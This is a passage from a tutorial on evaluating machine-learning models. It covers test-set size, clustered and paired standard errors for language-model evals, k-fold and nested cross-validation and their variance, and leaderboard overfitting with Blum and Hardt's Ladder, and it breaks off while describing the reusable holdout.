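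*Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers* also compared splits on real data, using gene-activity measurements. It found that training on two thirds of the cases was close to optimal when there were at least 100 cases and a strong signal. Smaller data sets needed a larger share for training.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, propose to calculate the split for each data set and model. Their method applies to squared error. The developer estimates the model's loss beyond the unavoidable noise at several split sizes, adds the variance of each estimate, and picks the size with the lowest total. If the noise is symmetric and has variance $\sigma^2$ throughout, the variance of the estimate is

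$$\frac{4\sigma^2 B}{n}$$

where $B$ is the average squared distance between the model and the true function on the $n$ withheld cases. The developer has to supply $\sigma^2$ from prior belief, since the data do not reveal it without strong assumptions. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that anyone who splits 80/20 by habit is implicitly assuming some level of noise.

The developer still has to judge how much certainty is worth, though, because the method adds a loss to its own variance and the two have different units. If the outcomes are lengths, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the loss by 10,000 and the variance by 100 million, which can change the recommended split. A weight on the variance could correct for this, but the developer would have to choose it. It seems simpler to decide how precise the score must be, withhold enough items for that, and train on the rest, provided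 the learning curve suggests that training without those items won't make the model too much worse.

### Small samples and items that come in groups

Real test scores are often less precise than the standard-error formula implies. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) examined 642 studies that predict a diagnosis or a mental state from brain images, with a median sample size of 89. Varoquaux estimated from simulations and real data that 90% of cross-validated accuracies fall within about 15 percentage points of the true accuracy for 30 samples, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. Binomial sampling error alone would give 7 points for 100 samples. The extra error comes from variation in the trained models and from samples that resemble each other.

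In a public contest to predict schizophrenia, the organisers scored each entry on 30 people and again on another 28, and the two scores commonly differed by as much as 15 points. Varoquaux also found that in most of the literature he examined, reported accuracy fell as sample size rose. He suggests that small studies produce some very high scores by luck and that journals publish those. Larger studies may also include more varied patients, who are harder to classify, so luck and selection may not explain the whole decline.

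Items that come in groups carry less information than their number suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a correction from the social sciences to tests of language models. For each group $c$, the evaluator subtracts the overall average score from the score on each item and adds up the differences. If $D_c$ is this total and $n$ is the number of items in the whole test, the corrected, or clustered, standard error is

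$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

The totals are small when each group has about the usual mixture of right and wrong answers, because the differences largely cancel, and large when a model tends to get all the items in a group right or all of them wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's analysis of models from his employer, Anthropic, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

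The correction matters even more when the developer withholds whole farms. Suppose 1,000 test photographs come from three farms, where the detector's error rates are 5%, 12% and 22%. The average is 13%, and treating the photographs as independent gives a 95% margin of about 2 points. But the farmer will use the detector on a new farm, and the developer has sampled only three. The standard error of their average is 4.9 points, and with so few farms the 95% margin is about 21 points. More photographs from the same three farms would barely narrow this margin, but adding ten farms with a hundred photographs each would narrow it a great deal.

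### Comparing two models on the same items

Developers often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's exact error. They can learn much more about this from the same test set by comparing the two models item by item. Suppose that detector A mislabels 80 of 1,000 test photographs and detector B mislabels 100. If the developer treats these as separate measurements, the difference is 2.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.5, so the test doesn't show which detector is better.

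Now suppose that both detectors fail on the same 60 photographs. Then A alone fails on 20 and B alone fails on 40. The shared failures cancel out in the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.020 + 0.040 - 0.020^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0077$$

The margin is now 1.5 points, so the evidence favours A. Miller expects that two language models will usually agree somewhat about which questions are hard, so he calls the gain from pairing "free". He recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. Someone who has only each model's overall score can't calculate the paired margin.

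Miller also shows how a table of scores can mislead without these figures. In his invented example, one model scores 2.5 points higher than its rival on a mathematics test, while the rival scores 3.1 points higher on a programming test and 2.7 points higher on a multilingual test. Only the difference on the mathematics test, which has 5,000 questions, is statistically significant. The programming test has only 164 questions and the multilingual questions come in groups, so both of those differences are within the margin of error. From the scores alone, the rival would look better because it leads on two of the three tests.

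### Refitting on all the data

Once the test is over, the developer can put the withheld photographs back and train the final detector on everything. In the University of Edinburgh notes, Murray and Onken describe a milder version that adds back only the validation data, after the developer has chosen the settings. If the developer runs the test after this refit, the score applies directly to the refitted model. Cross-validation, the subject of the next section, also gets more use out of withheld data.

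If the developer retrains the model on all the data, including the test data, the old score describes the discarded model. It is still a useful estimate for the new one, provided that the training procedure is the same and that more data of the same kind help. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the detector trained on 900 has an error of 8.3% and the one retrained on all of them 8.2%. The old score overstates the new detector's error by less than 0.2 points on average, which is negligible next to the score's standard error of 2.8 points. If half the photographs are withheld, the bias and the standard error are both 1.3 points.

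These averages do not protect against a bad training run. Murray and Onken usually avoid refitting in their own research, partly because a fair comparison with earlier work requires the same training data, and partly because a neural network can end up with quite different parameters on each run. An unlucky refit may be worse than the model it replaces, and the developer has no withheld data left to check it with. If the developer used validation data to decide when to stop training, the old stopping point also may not suit the larger data set.

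Two precautions take little effort. One is to withhold perhaps 100 photographs, which is too few to measure a small improvement but enough to notice if the error rate has risen from 8% to 30%. The other is to run the old and new detectors on a few thousand fresh, unlabelled photographs. Where the detectors agree, they are both right or both wrong, so if they disagree on 2% of photographs from some source, their error rates on that source can't differ by more than 2 percentage points.

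### The price of testing a language model

The developer of a large language model can withhold enough text for testing with almost no loss of training data. Withholding ten million words from a corpus of ten trillion removes one millionth of it, and ten million words are plenty for measuring how well the model predicts similar text. Most users, however, want a model that can solve problems, and someone has to write and check the problems used to measure that.

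Here the cost of a test set is mainly the price of its items. At an invented price of \$300 per finished item, 1,000 items cost \$300,000, and halving the margin of error would take 3,000 more, at another \$900,000. Discarding items raises the price of those that remain. Each arithmetic problem that Zhang and colleagues kept for GSM1k cost them about 1.75 times the price of a commissioned one. The model also can't learn from problems reserved for testing, but for a few thousand problems this loss usually matters less than the expense.

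Miller gives a formula for deciding how many questions to commission. To detect a true difference $\delta$ between models A and B in 80% of tests, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the evaluator needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the models' expected scores. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances this adds when each model answers once. $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers the evaluator collects per question.

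With $\omega^2 = 1/9$, no randomness in the scores and a difference of 3 points, the formula gives 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. This may be too few if the answers vary. With $\sigma_A^2 = \sigma_B^2 = 1/6$, values he uses elsewhere, the formula gives about 3,900 questions with one answer each, or 1,260 with ten. Extra answers are a partial substitute for extra questions. They are a good choice when an expert has to write each question and the model answers in seconds, but less so when each answer takes the model hours. They also can't reduce $\omega^2$, so beyond some point only new questions help.

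Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, each probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the score is exactly as noisy as before, and collecting more answers no longer reduces the noise.

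In 2024 Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from most question-and-answer tests of language models. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included them, but he thought those for reading tests were probably too narrow because they didn't account for the grouping of questions by passage. Error bars are now a routine item in research checklists. The checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for authors to explain how they calculated their error bars, whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation they cover, such as the split of the data or the random starting point of training.

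For large models, the last of these, variation between training runs, is the hardest to measure. An error bar calculated from the test questions applies to one finished model. It does not show how much the score would change if the developer retrained the model with a different random start, which matters when the claim is that a new training method is better than an old one. Measuring this takes several training runs, and few developers can afford to repeat their largest. They can repeat smaller ones, but the variation may be different at full scale.

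## Running k-fold cross-validation and reading the result

A single split of the 1,000 photographs was unlikely to give the farmer both a good detector and enough evidence that it was good. Cross-validation eases this problem by testing on each photograph once and training on it in every other round, but the developer has to fit the model several times and interpret the result more carefully than an ordinary test score.

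### The procedure and its cost

To run k-fold cross-validation on $n$ cases, the developer does the following:

1. Divide the cases at random into $k$ parts of equal size, called folds. (If the cases come in groups, each group stays in one fold.)
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the other $k-1$ folds, repeating any screening or rescaling of the data from scratch.
3. Record the loss on each case in the fold set aside.
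4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has served once as the test.
5. Average the $n$ losses.

If $\hat{f}^{(-i)}$ is the model fitted without the fold that contains case $i$, the estimate is

$$CV_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, \hat{f}^{(-i)}(x_i))$$

K-fold cross-validation takes $k$ fits, plus one more for the final model, which the developer usually fits to all the data. Repeated k-fold runs the procedure $R$ times with new random divisions and averages the results, which takes $Rk$ fits. Leave-one-out sets $k$ to $n$, the number of cases, so each fold contains one case. It takes $n$ fits, and the data can be divided in only one way.

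If the cow detector takes an hour to train, ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 photographs takes ten hours. Repeating it twenty times takes more than eight days, and leave-one-out takes about six weeks.

### Leave-one-out by hand

Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model predicts every new number as the mean of the numbers it was fitted to. The mean is 3, the squared errors are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the training error is 2. Leave-one-out predicts each number from the other four:

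| Number left out | Mean of the other four | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.5625 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 1.5625 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The average held-out error is 3.125, more than 50% higher than the training error. The training error is lower because each number was included in the mean used to predict it, which moved the mean closer to that number.

The usual unbiased estimate of the variance from these five numbers is 2.5. With that variance, predicting a new number from the mean of five numbers has an expected squared error of $2.5 \times (1 + 1/5) = 3$, and predicting it from the mean of four has $2.5 \times (1 + 1/4) = 3.125$. Leave-one-out gives exactly 3.125. This is slightly too high for the model the analyst will use, because that model is fitted to all five numbers and leave-one-out tests models fitted to four.

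### Leave-one-out without refitting

For linear regression fitted by least squares, a single fit is enough. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the prediction for case $i$ from the fit to all the data, and $\tilde{y}_i$ the prediction from the fit without case $i$. Each full-data prediction is a weighted sum of all the outcomes,

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{j} h_{ij}\, y_j$$

where the weights depend only on the inputs. The weight $h_{ii}$ that case $i$ has in its own prediction is its leverage.

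Now replace the outcome $y_i$ with $\tilde{y}_i$ and fit the regression to all $n$ cases again. The line fitted without case $i$ already minimises the squared error on the other cases, and it passes exactly through the replaced point, so it is also the best fit to the altered data. Its prediction for case $i$ is therefore both $\tilde{y}_i$ and the weighted sum with $\tilde{y}_i$ in place of $y_i$:

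$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i - h_{ii}\,y_i + h_{ii}\,\tilde{y}_i$$

Subtracting both sides from $y_i$ and rearranging gives

$$y_i - \tilde{y}_i = \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{1 - h_{ii}}$$

The leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. In the example with five numbers, every leverage is 1/5, so the residual of 2 becomes $2/0.8 = 2.5$ and the residual of 1 becomes 1.25, as in the table. The formula is undefined for a case with a leverage of 1, because the other cases can't determine the regression.

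The same argument applies to ridge regression, which adds a fixed penalty on large coefficients, but not to a neural network or to a regression whose variables the analyst chose by looking at the outcomes.

### What the number estimates

Ten-fold cross-validation tests ten detectors, but the farmer will install an eleventh, fitted to all the photographs, and wants to know its population error. A researcher who proposes a new training method is more interested in the average population error of the detectors the method would produce from many samples of 1,000 photographs.

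Cross-validation may not closely estimate the error of the detector in hand, even though it uses the same photographs. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for least-squares regression the estimate is closer to the average error of models fitted to different training sets from the same population than to the error of the model in hand.

Two samples can give the same leave-one-out error even when the models fitted to them have different true errors. Suppose the model predicts the sample mean, the true mean is 3, and new numbers scatter around it with variance $\sigma^2$. The sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a mean of 3, so the model's expected squared error on new numbers is $\sigma^2$. The sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has a mean of 4, so the expected error is $\sigma^2 + 1$. The leave-one-out error is 3.125 for both, because adding one to every number leaves the differences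 between them unchanged. It depends only on the sample's spread, which, for normally distributed numbers, carries no information about how far the sample mean is from the true mean.

The general proof uses the same argument and assumes a correct linear model with normal noise of constant variance. Under these assumptions, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, while the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, and for given inputs the two are independent. The analyst would therefore learn just as much about the fitted model's error from cross-validation on a second data set with the same inputs and fresh outcomes.

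This matters most when the model has many coefficients for the number of cases. With few coefficients and many cases, models fitted to different samples have nearly the same error, so it makes little difference which error the analyst is estimating. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of model. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the error of the model in hand. In another experiment, the estimate tracked that error weakly when the fit included a penalty on large coefficients.

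A developer who needs the error of one particular detector should test that detector on photographs it was not fitted to.

### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

To get a margin of error, most analysts divide the standard deviation of the $n$ losses by $\sqrt{n}$, as they would for an ordinary test set. That formula assumes the losses are independent, which they aren't in cross-validation. The same model predicts every case in a fold. With ten folds, any two models share eight ninths of their training data, and each case helps train the models that predict the cases in other folds. If the shared data are misleading, all the models do badly together.

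Let $a_1$ be the variance of a single loss, $a_2$ the covariance of two losses in the same fold and $a_3$ the covariance of two losses in different folds. If each fold holds $m = n/k$ cases, then

$$Var(CV_k) = \frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n}$$

The variance of a k-fold cross-validation estimate is a weighted sum of three terms: the variance of the error on a single case ($a_1$), the covariance between errors on two cases in the same fold ($a_2$), and the covariance between errors on two cases in different folds ($a_3$). The usual formula keeps only the first term. With 1,000 cases and ten folds, the weights are 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9, so if $a_2$ and $a_3$ are each only a thousandth of $a_1$, the true variance is about twice what the usual formula gives.

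Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a penalised logistic regression. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution, so estimating the two covariances from the losses and adding the missing terms cannot solve the problem in general. To see the difficulty, let the mean loss be $\mu$. The squares and products of the losses then have expected values $a_1 + \mu^2$, $a_2 + \mu^2$ and $a_3 + \mu^2$. Raising all three $a$'s and lowering $\mu^2$ by the same amount leaves these expected values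 unchanged. But the variance of the estimate rises by that amount, because the three multipliers in its formula add up to 1. No formula built from the squares and products of one run's losses can therefore be right on average in both situations.

Repeating k-fold with new divisions doesn't supply the missing information, because the spread between repeats reflects only how the sample was divided, not which sample was drawn. Leave-one-out allows only one division, so it returns 3.125 for the five numbers every time and the spread is zero.

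### A corrected interval

Bates and colleagues get around the difficulty by comparing cross-validation with fresh cases many times. They call their method nested cross-validation, a name that researchers also use for a scheme for choosing between models. Its steps are:

1. Divide the data into $k$ folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other $k-1$ folds.
3. Fit a model to all of those $k-1$ folds and find its average loss on the fold set aside.
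4. Record the squared difference between the results of steps 2 and 3.
5. Record the variance of the losses on the fold set aside, divided by the number of cases in it.
6. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions.

The squared difference in step 4 is large both because the cross-validation estimate is off and because the score on a small fold is noisy. Step 5 estimates the noise with the ordinary formula, which works here because the cases set aside are independent once the model is fixed. The average of step 4 minus the average of step 5 therefore estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and the square root of this estimate replaces the usual standard error. Bates and colleagues also rescale the result, because it applies to a sample one fold smaller than the full sample, and correct the centre of the interval for the smaller training sets.

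The intervals below should all miss the error of the model in hand 10% of the time.

| Data | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width of nested interval relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 cases, 20 features, best possible error 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, 90 cases, 1,000 independent features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, 200 cases, 1,000 independent features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
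| Crime rates, 50 communities | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates, 100 communities | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats from radar and optical data, 100 cases | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

The intervals from nested cross-validation come much closer to the target coverage, though they are still too narrow in the hardest cases. They need about 1,000 times as many model fits as the usual interval. This took ten seconds on a personal computer for a small logistic regression, but would take more than a year for a detector that trains for an hour. The usual interval improves as the data grow. With 20 features and ordinary linear regression, its coverage was poor until there were about 400 cases.

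### Choosing k

Each model in cross-validation trains on only $(k-1)/k$ of the data, so the procedure usually overestimates the final model's error slightly. On the learning curve from the 1,000-photograph example, the overestimate falls from 1.3 percentage points with two folds to 0.2 with ten and almost zero with leave-one-out.

That would favour as many folds as the developer can run. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) argue that the common objection to this is generally wrong. The objection is that leave-one-out trains its models on almost identical data, so their errors are highly correlated and the average of those errors is highly variable.

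Their argument follows each case through its two roles. A case affects the estimate through its own loss when it is in the test fold, and through the models it helps to fit the rest of the time. In k-fold cross-validation every case provides exactly $1/n$ of the testing and $1/n$ of the training, whatever $k$ is. More folds mean that any two models share more data, but no case gains a larger share of the total. To first order, meaning that terms much smaller than $1/n$ are left out, the variance is

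$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma}{n}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of a case's effect through testing, $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of its effect through training, and $\gamma$ the covariance of the two effects. The number of folds does not appear.

Predicting the mean of normally distributed numbers is simple enough to check this exactly. The variance of the estimate works out as

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{n^2}\left(2(n-k) + \frac{2k^4}{(k-1)^3}\right)$$

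With 100 numbers and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the true expected error of the final model is 1.0100, and cross-validation behaves as follows:

| Folds | Fits | Expected estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0200 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0125 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0111 | 0.0207 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 100 | 1.0101 | 0.0206 |

The variance barely changes after five folds, and leave-one-out has the lowest.

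For other models, O'Connell and Speiser need several conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the division into folds ignores their values.
- The order of the training cases doesn't affect the fit, and the effect of a single training case shrinks as the training set grows.
- Effects that depend on several cases jointly add much less than $1/n$ to the variance.
- As the sample grows, the effects of a case settle to the same limits whatever fraction of the data the model trains on.

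An analyst can accidentally break the last condition, for example by setting a ridge penalty based on the size of the full sample and using it unchanged in every fold. Joint effects are larger when each prediction depends on only a few training cases.

Leave-one-out has the smallest variance if, in addition, the part of the variance due to sampling does not rise as training sets grow. O'Connell and Speiser consider this normal for a well-behaved method, but constructed exceptions. They checked their formulas by simulation on a kernel smoother, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby cases. With 250 cases, the variance of the estimated squared error fell steadily from two folds to leave-one-out. This is good evidence that the formulas are right, but weaker evidence about large neural networks or samples as small as those in the simulations of Bates and colleagues.

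More folds can make the estimate worse when the measure is based on pairs of cases. The AUC, for instance, is the proportion of pairs (one positive case and one negative) in which the model gives the positive case the higher score. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares only cases in the same fold, so ten folds use a tenth of the pairs. In the same simulations, the AUC estimate had a lower variance with five folds than with ten. An analyst can use every pair by dividing each class into $k$ folds and holding out each combination of a positive and a negative fold, but this requires fitting the model $k^2$ times.

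The formulas also give a reason to prefer k-fold to repeated random splitting, in which the developer draws a new random test set each time. This comparison needs only the first three conditions. Ten random draws of a tenth of the photographs require ten fits, the same as ten-fold cross-validation, but about 35% of the photographs are never used for testing and about a quarter are used more than once. If the effects through training are negligible, the variance is 1.9 times that of ten-fold cross-validation, and reducing the excess to 10% would take 90 fits.

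The effects through training are not always negligible, and the usual interval omits them at any sample size. They vanish in large samples if the analyst reports the same smooth loss that the model was fitted to minimise. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, they made up 45% of the first-order variance of the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

Five or ten folds are a sensible default when each fit takes a lot of compute. A developer who can run more fits will usually do better by adding folds than by repeating the cross-validation, and should use leave-one-out wherever the leverage formula gives the result without extra fits.

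### How much data it takes to judge a training procedure

Cross-validation may estimate a procedure's average error well without giving a guarantee. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) studied what a guarantee would require. In their setting, an analyst can run the procedure as often as they like, on real or simulated data, but can't reason from its code. The analyst wants a test that approves a bad procedure at most 5% of the time, whatever the procedure and the data.

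Suppose one procedure always produces a perfect detector from 1,000 training photographs. A second procedure does the same unless the photographs include a certain rare object, in which case it produces a detector that is always wrong. If the object appears in 10% of samples of 1,000, the second procedure's average error is 10%. But 90% of the time, an analyst with about 1,000 photographs will have none that show the object, and then can't tell the two procedures apart. So if a test approves the perfect procedure with probability $\pi$, it approves the second with probability at least $0.9\pi$. Suppose the test requires an average error below 10% and may wrongly approve a procedure at most 5% of the time. Then $0.9\pi$ can be at most 5%, so the perfect procedure passes at most 5.6% of the time.

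The general limit has the same form. Let $N$ be the number of cases available, $n$ the size of the training set, $\tau$ the error the procedure has to beat, $R$ its true average error and $\alpha$ the tolerated rate of false approvals. If the worst possible error is 100%, the chance of approval is at most about

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-R}{1-\tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

For a perfect procedure, with a threshold of 10% and a false-approval rate of 5%, this reaches 1 only when $N$ is about 28 times $n$, or 28,000 photographs when $n$ is 1,000. A crude test comes close to this limit. The developer trains detectors on separate batches of 1,000 photographs, tests each on one new photograph, and approves the procedure after 29 correct answers in a row. To test one finished detector to the same standard, the developer needs 29 withheld photographs, all classified correctly.

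Luo and Barber also asked whether it helps to assume that the procedure is stable, meaning that removing one training case changes its predictions little. The assumption helps only if the procedure is so stable that models trained on different samples have nearly the same error, in which case testing a single model is enough.

The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every procedure, and procedures that collapse because of one rare photograph are probably uncommon. O'Connell and Speiser's conditions exclude such procedures by restricting how much a single training case can matter. But an analyst who relies on these conditions is assuming that they hold. Luo and Barber cite an earlier result by Kim and Barber that running a procedure on limited data can't prove it stable either.

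### When the model can be trained only once

Ten-fold cross-validation of a model that costs \$50 million to train would cost \$500 million, before the final fit. Developers of large language models therefore train once and score the finished model on withheld data. This measures the error of the model people will use, and a withheld set of reasonable size is enough for that purpose. But it doesn't provide the evidence about the training method that cross-validation would.

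Cross-validation is still possible for parts of a model that are quick to refit. The developer of the cow detector might keep a large image network that someone else trained fixed, and fit only a final linear layer to the 1,000 photographs. Ten fits of that layer take seconds, and with least squares or ridge regression, the leverage formula gives all 1,000 leave-one-out predictions from one fit. The estimate is fair only if the large network did not train on the same photographs.

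## Reusing the same test data to choose between models

Most developers score many candidate models on the same withheld data and keep the one with the best score. Luck inflates that score by an amount that depends on how many models they tried and whether earlier scores influenced later models.

### How choosing the winner inflates its score

Suppose a developer has 100 cow detectors, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and their mistakes are independent. On 1,000 test photographs, each score has a standard error of 1.26 points. The best of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 83%, but the farmer who installs it will get 80%. This inflation occurs even without contamination, and it occurs in the same way if a developer discards whole training runs that do badly on a test.

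| Models tested on 1,000 items | Average score of the best, if all have a true accuracy of 80% | Margin that covers every model with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 82% | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 83% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 84% | 7.3 points |

The inflation is smaller when the models resemble each other. Detectors trained on the same photographs make many of the same mistakes, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between scores is 0.75, the inflation is half what it would be with uncorrelated scores.

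Real candidates also differ in quality, so choosing by score finds better models. If the true accuracies of the 100 detectors vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the winner will on average score 84.5% and have a true accuracy of 82.2%. Choosing by score gains the developer 2.2 points of true accuracy, but the winner's score is too high by about the same amount.

The last column of the table extends Hoeffding's inequality from one model to several. The probability that at least one of $K$ scores is off by $e$ or more is at most $K$ times the limit for a single score, or $2K\exp(-2ne^2)$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $d$ gives

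$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2n}}$$

This margin holds whichever model the developer picks, even if the models' mistakes aren't independent. It grows slowly with the number of models, reaching only 8.0 points for 10,000. But it holds only if the developer fixes the list of models before seeing any of their test scores.

### When each model depends on earlier scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that breaks this condition. Someone who knows nothing about cows can carry it out on 1,000 test photographs with hidden labels:

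1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses and note the score of each.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each photograph, take the majority answer among the lists kept, and submit the result.

The lists kept are right about 51.3% of the time on average. A majority vote of 500 such lists is right on about 71% of the test photographs, but would be right only half the time on new ones. The test score is therefore about 21 points too high, whereas the margin for 1,001 models fixed in advance is only 7.3 points. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score became strongly biased, while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

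The margin fails because the final vote depends on the test labels. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to keep or drop 1,000 lists, and the labels determine which of the resulting votes the attacker submits. A safe margin would have to cover every vote the attacker might have submitted, and with $K = 2^{1000}$ it is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. With $k$ submissions, this attack inflates the score roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the margin for models fixed in advance grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k}$.

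An honest developer can do something similar slowly and by accident. In the University of Edinburgh notes, Murray and Onken describe a researcher who gets a disappointing test score, changes something and tests again, keeping the change only if the score rises. Each test seems harmless, but the effects build up. Their example is a contestant on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, who knew about cross-validation and overfitting. The contestant reached second place on the public leaderboard but finished below one of the baselines in the final ranking, which used different data.

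### A separate final test set

The simplest remedy is to withhold another set of data and use it once. Kaggle does this by dividing each test set into a public part, used for the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, used to determine the winner. Murray and Onken advise researchers to put some data aside, ignore it during most of the work, and test only the most interesting models on it at the end.

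A margin of 5.1 points covers all five finalists on 1,000 photographs because the developer fixed the list beforehand. The developer can use these photographs only once for this purpose. If the final score is disappointing and the developer goes back to improve the detector, the final test set becomes validation data, and a fair score for the improved detector requires new photographs.

A published test set is harder to protect because other researchers will use it too. Murray and Onken recommend publishing validation scores for intermediate models as well as the final test score. Other researchers can then compare their unfinished systems with the validation scores, so they have less reason to use the test set early and often.

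### Cross-validation inside cross-validation

A developer with little data may not be able to spare a final test set. If they use ordinary cross-validation instead, choosing the candidate with the best cross-validated score still inflates that score. For example, if twenty candidates are no better than independent coin tosses, the best will score about 59% on 100 cases.

The remedy is the second layer of omissions that Stone proposed in 1974, which researchers usually call nested cross-validation. (The interval method of Bates and colleagues shares the name.) With ten outer folds and five inner ones, the steps are:

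1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds and cross-validate every candidate on them.
3. Refit the winning candidate to all of the remaining data.
4. Score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the ten scores.
6. To obtain the model for use, apply steps 2 and 3 to the whole data set.

The cases in each outer fold are not used to make the choice that they test, so the winner among the coin tosses would score 50% on average. The result estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the choice, when it runs on nine tenths of the data. It does not estimate the error of any one candidate, because different rounds may choose different ones. The usual confidence intervals are still too narrow, for the reasons given in the previous section.

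With twenty candidates, each outer round takes 101 fits, so ten rounds and the final selection take 1,111 fits. If a detector trains in an hour, that is more than six weeks of computing. Murray and Onken warn that careful cross-validation can be "a confusing and costly mess". They advise beginners to find a problem with more data, or to use Bayesian methods that can set a model's options without separate validation data.

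Nested cross-validation corrects only for choices made inside the loop. If a developer sees the nested score, adds a few more candidates and runs everything again, they have started to overfit the outer folds.

### The Ladder

A contest organiser may want to show scores while people are still working on their models. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm makes this safer by publishing a new score only when it beats the participant's best published score by more than a step size the organiser chooses. Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and a participant's published error is 8%. If the next submission has an error of 7.4%, the leaderboard still shows 8%. If it has an error of 6.8%, the leaderboard shows 7%, the new error rounded to the nearest step.

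With a step of 1 point, a participant can see at most about a hundred improvements, however many models they submit. Every other submission gets the same answer as the one before. This greatly limits how many different histories of answers a participant could see, and therefore how many models they could submit in response. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories and use that number in the margin for models fixed in advance.

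They prove that the published score stays close to the true error of the best model so far. For $k$ submissions and a suitable step size, the worst-case gap between the two grows in proportion to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so extra submissions make little difference. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. But the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 test items, 1,000 submissions and the best step size, the theorem limits the gap only to about 16 points with 95% confidence.

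The Ladder did better than this in simulation. Blum and Hardt used a version that needs no fixed step size and publishes a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models, compared item by item. They adapted the majority-vote attack to this version by keeping the random lists that set a new record. The published score was wrong by no more than the luck of the best random list would explain. Records become rarer as the best score rises, so the attacker collects very few useful lists.

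In a rerun of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does not distort an ordinary leaderboard's ranking, but not that contests need it.

The protection means that participants don't learn whether an unsuccessful submission was almost as good as their best or much worse. If the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team, the guarantee also assumes that nobody enters under several accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the method that leads to severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the test sample is small.

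### The reusable holdout

The Ladder tracks only the best model so far. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method for analysts who want an estimate for every model they try. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the withheld data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm does the following:

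1. It compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the withheld data.
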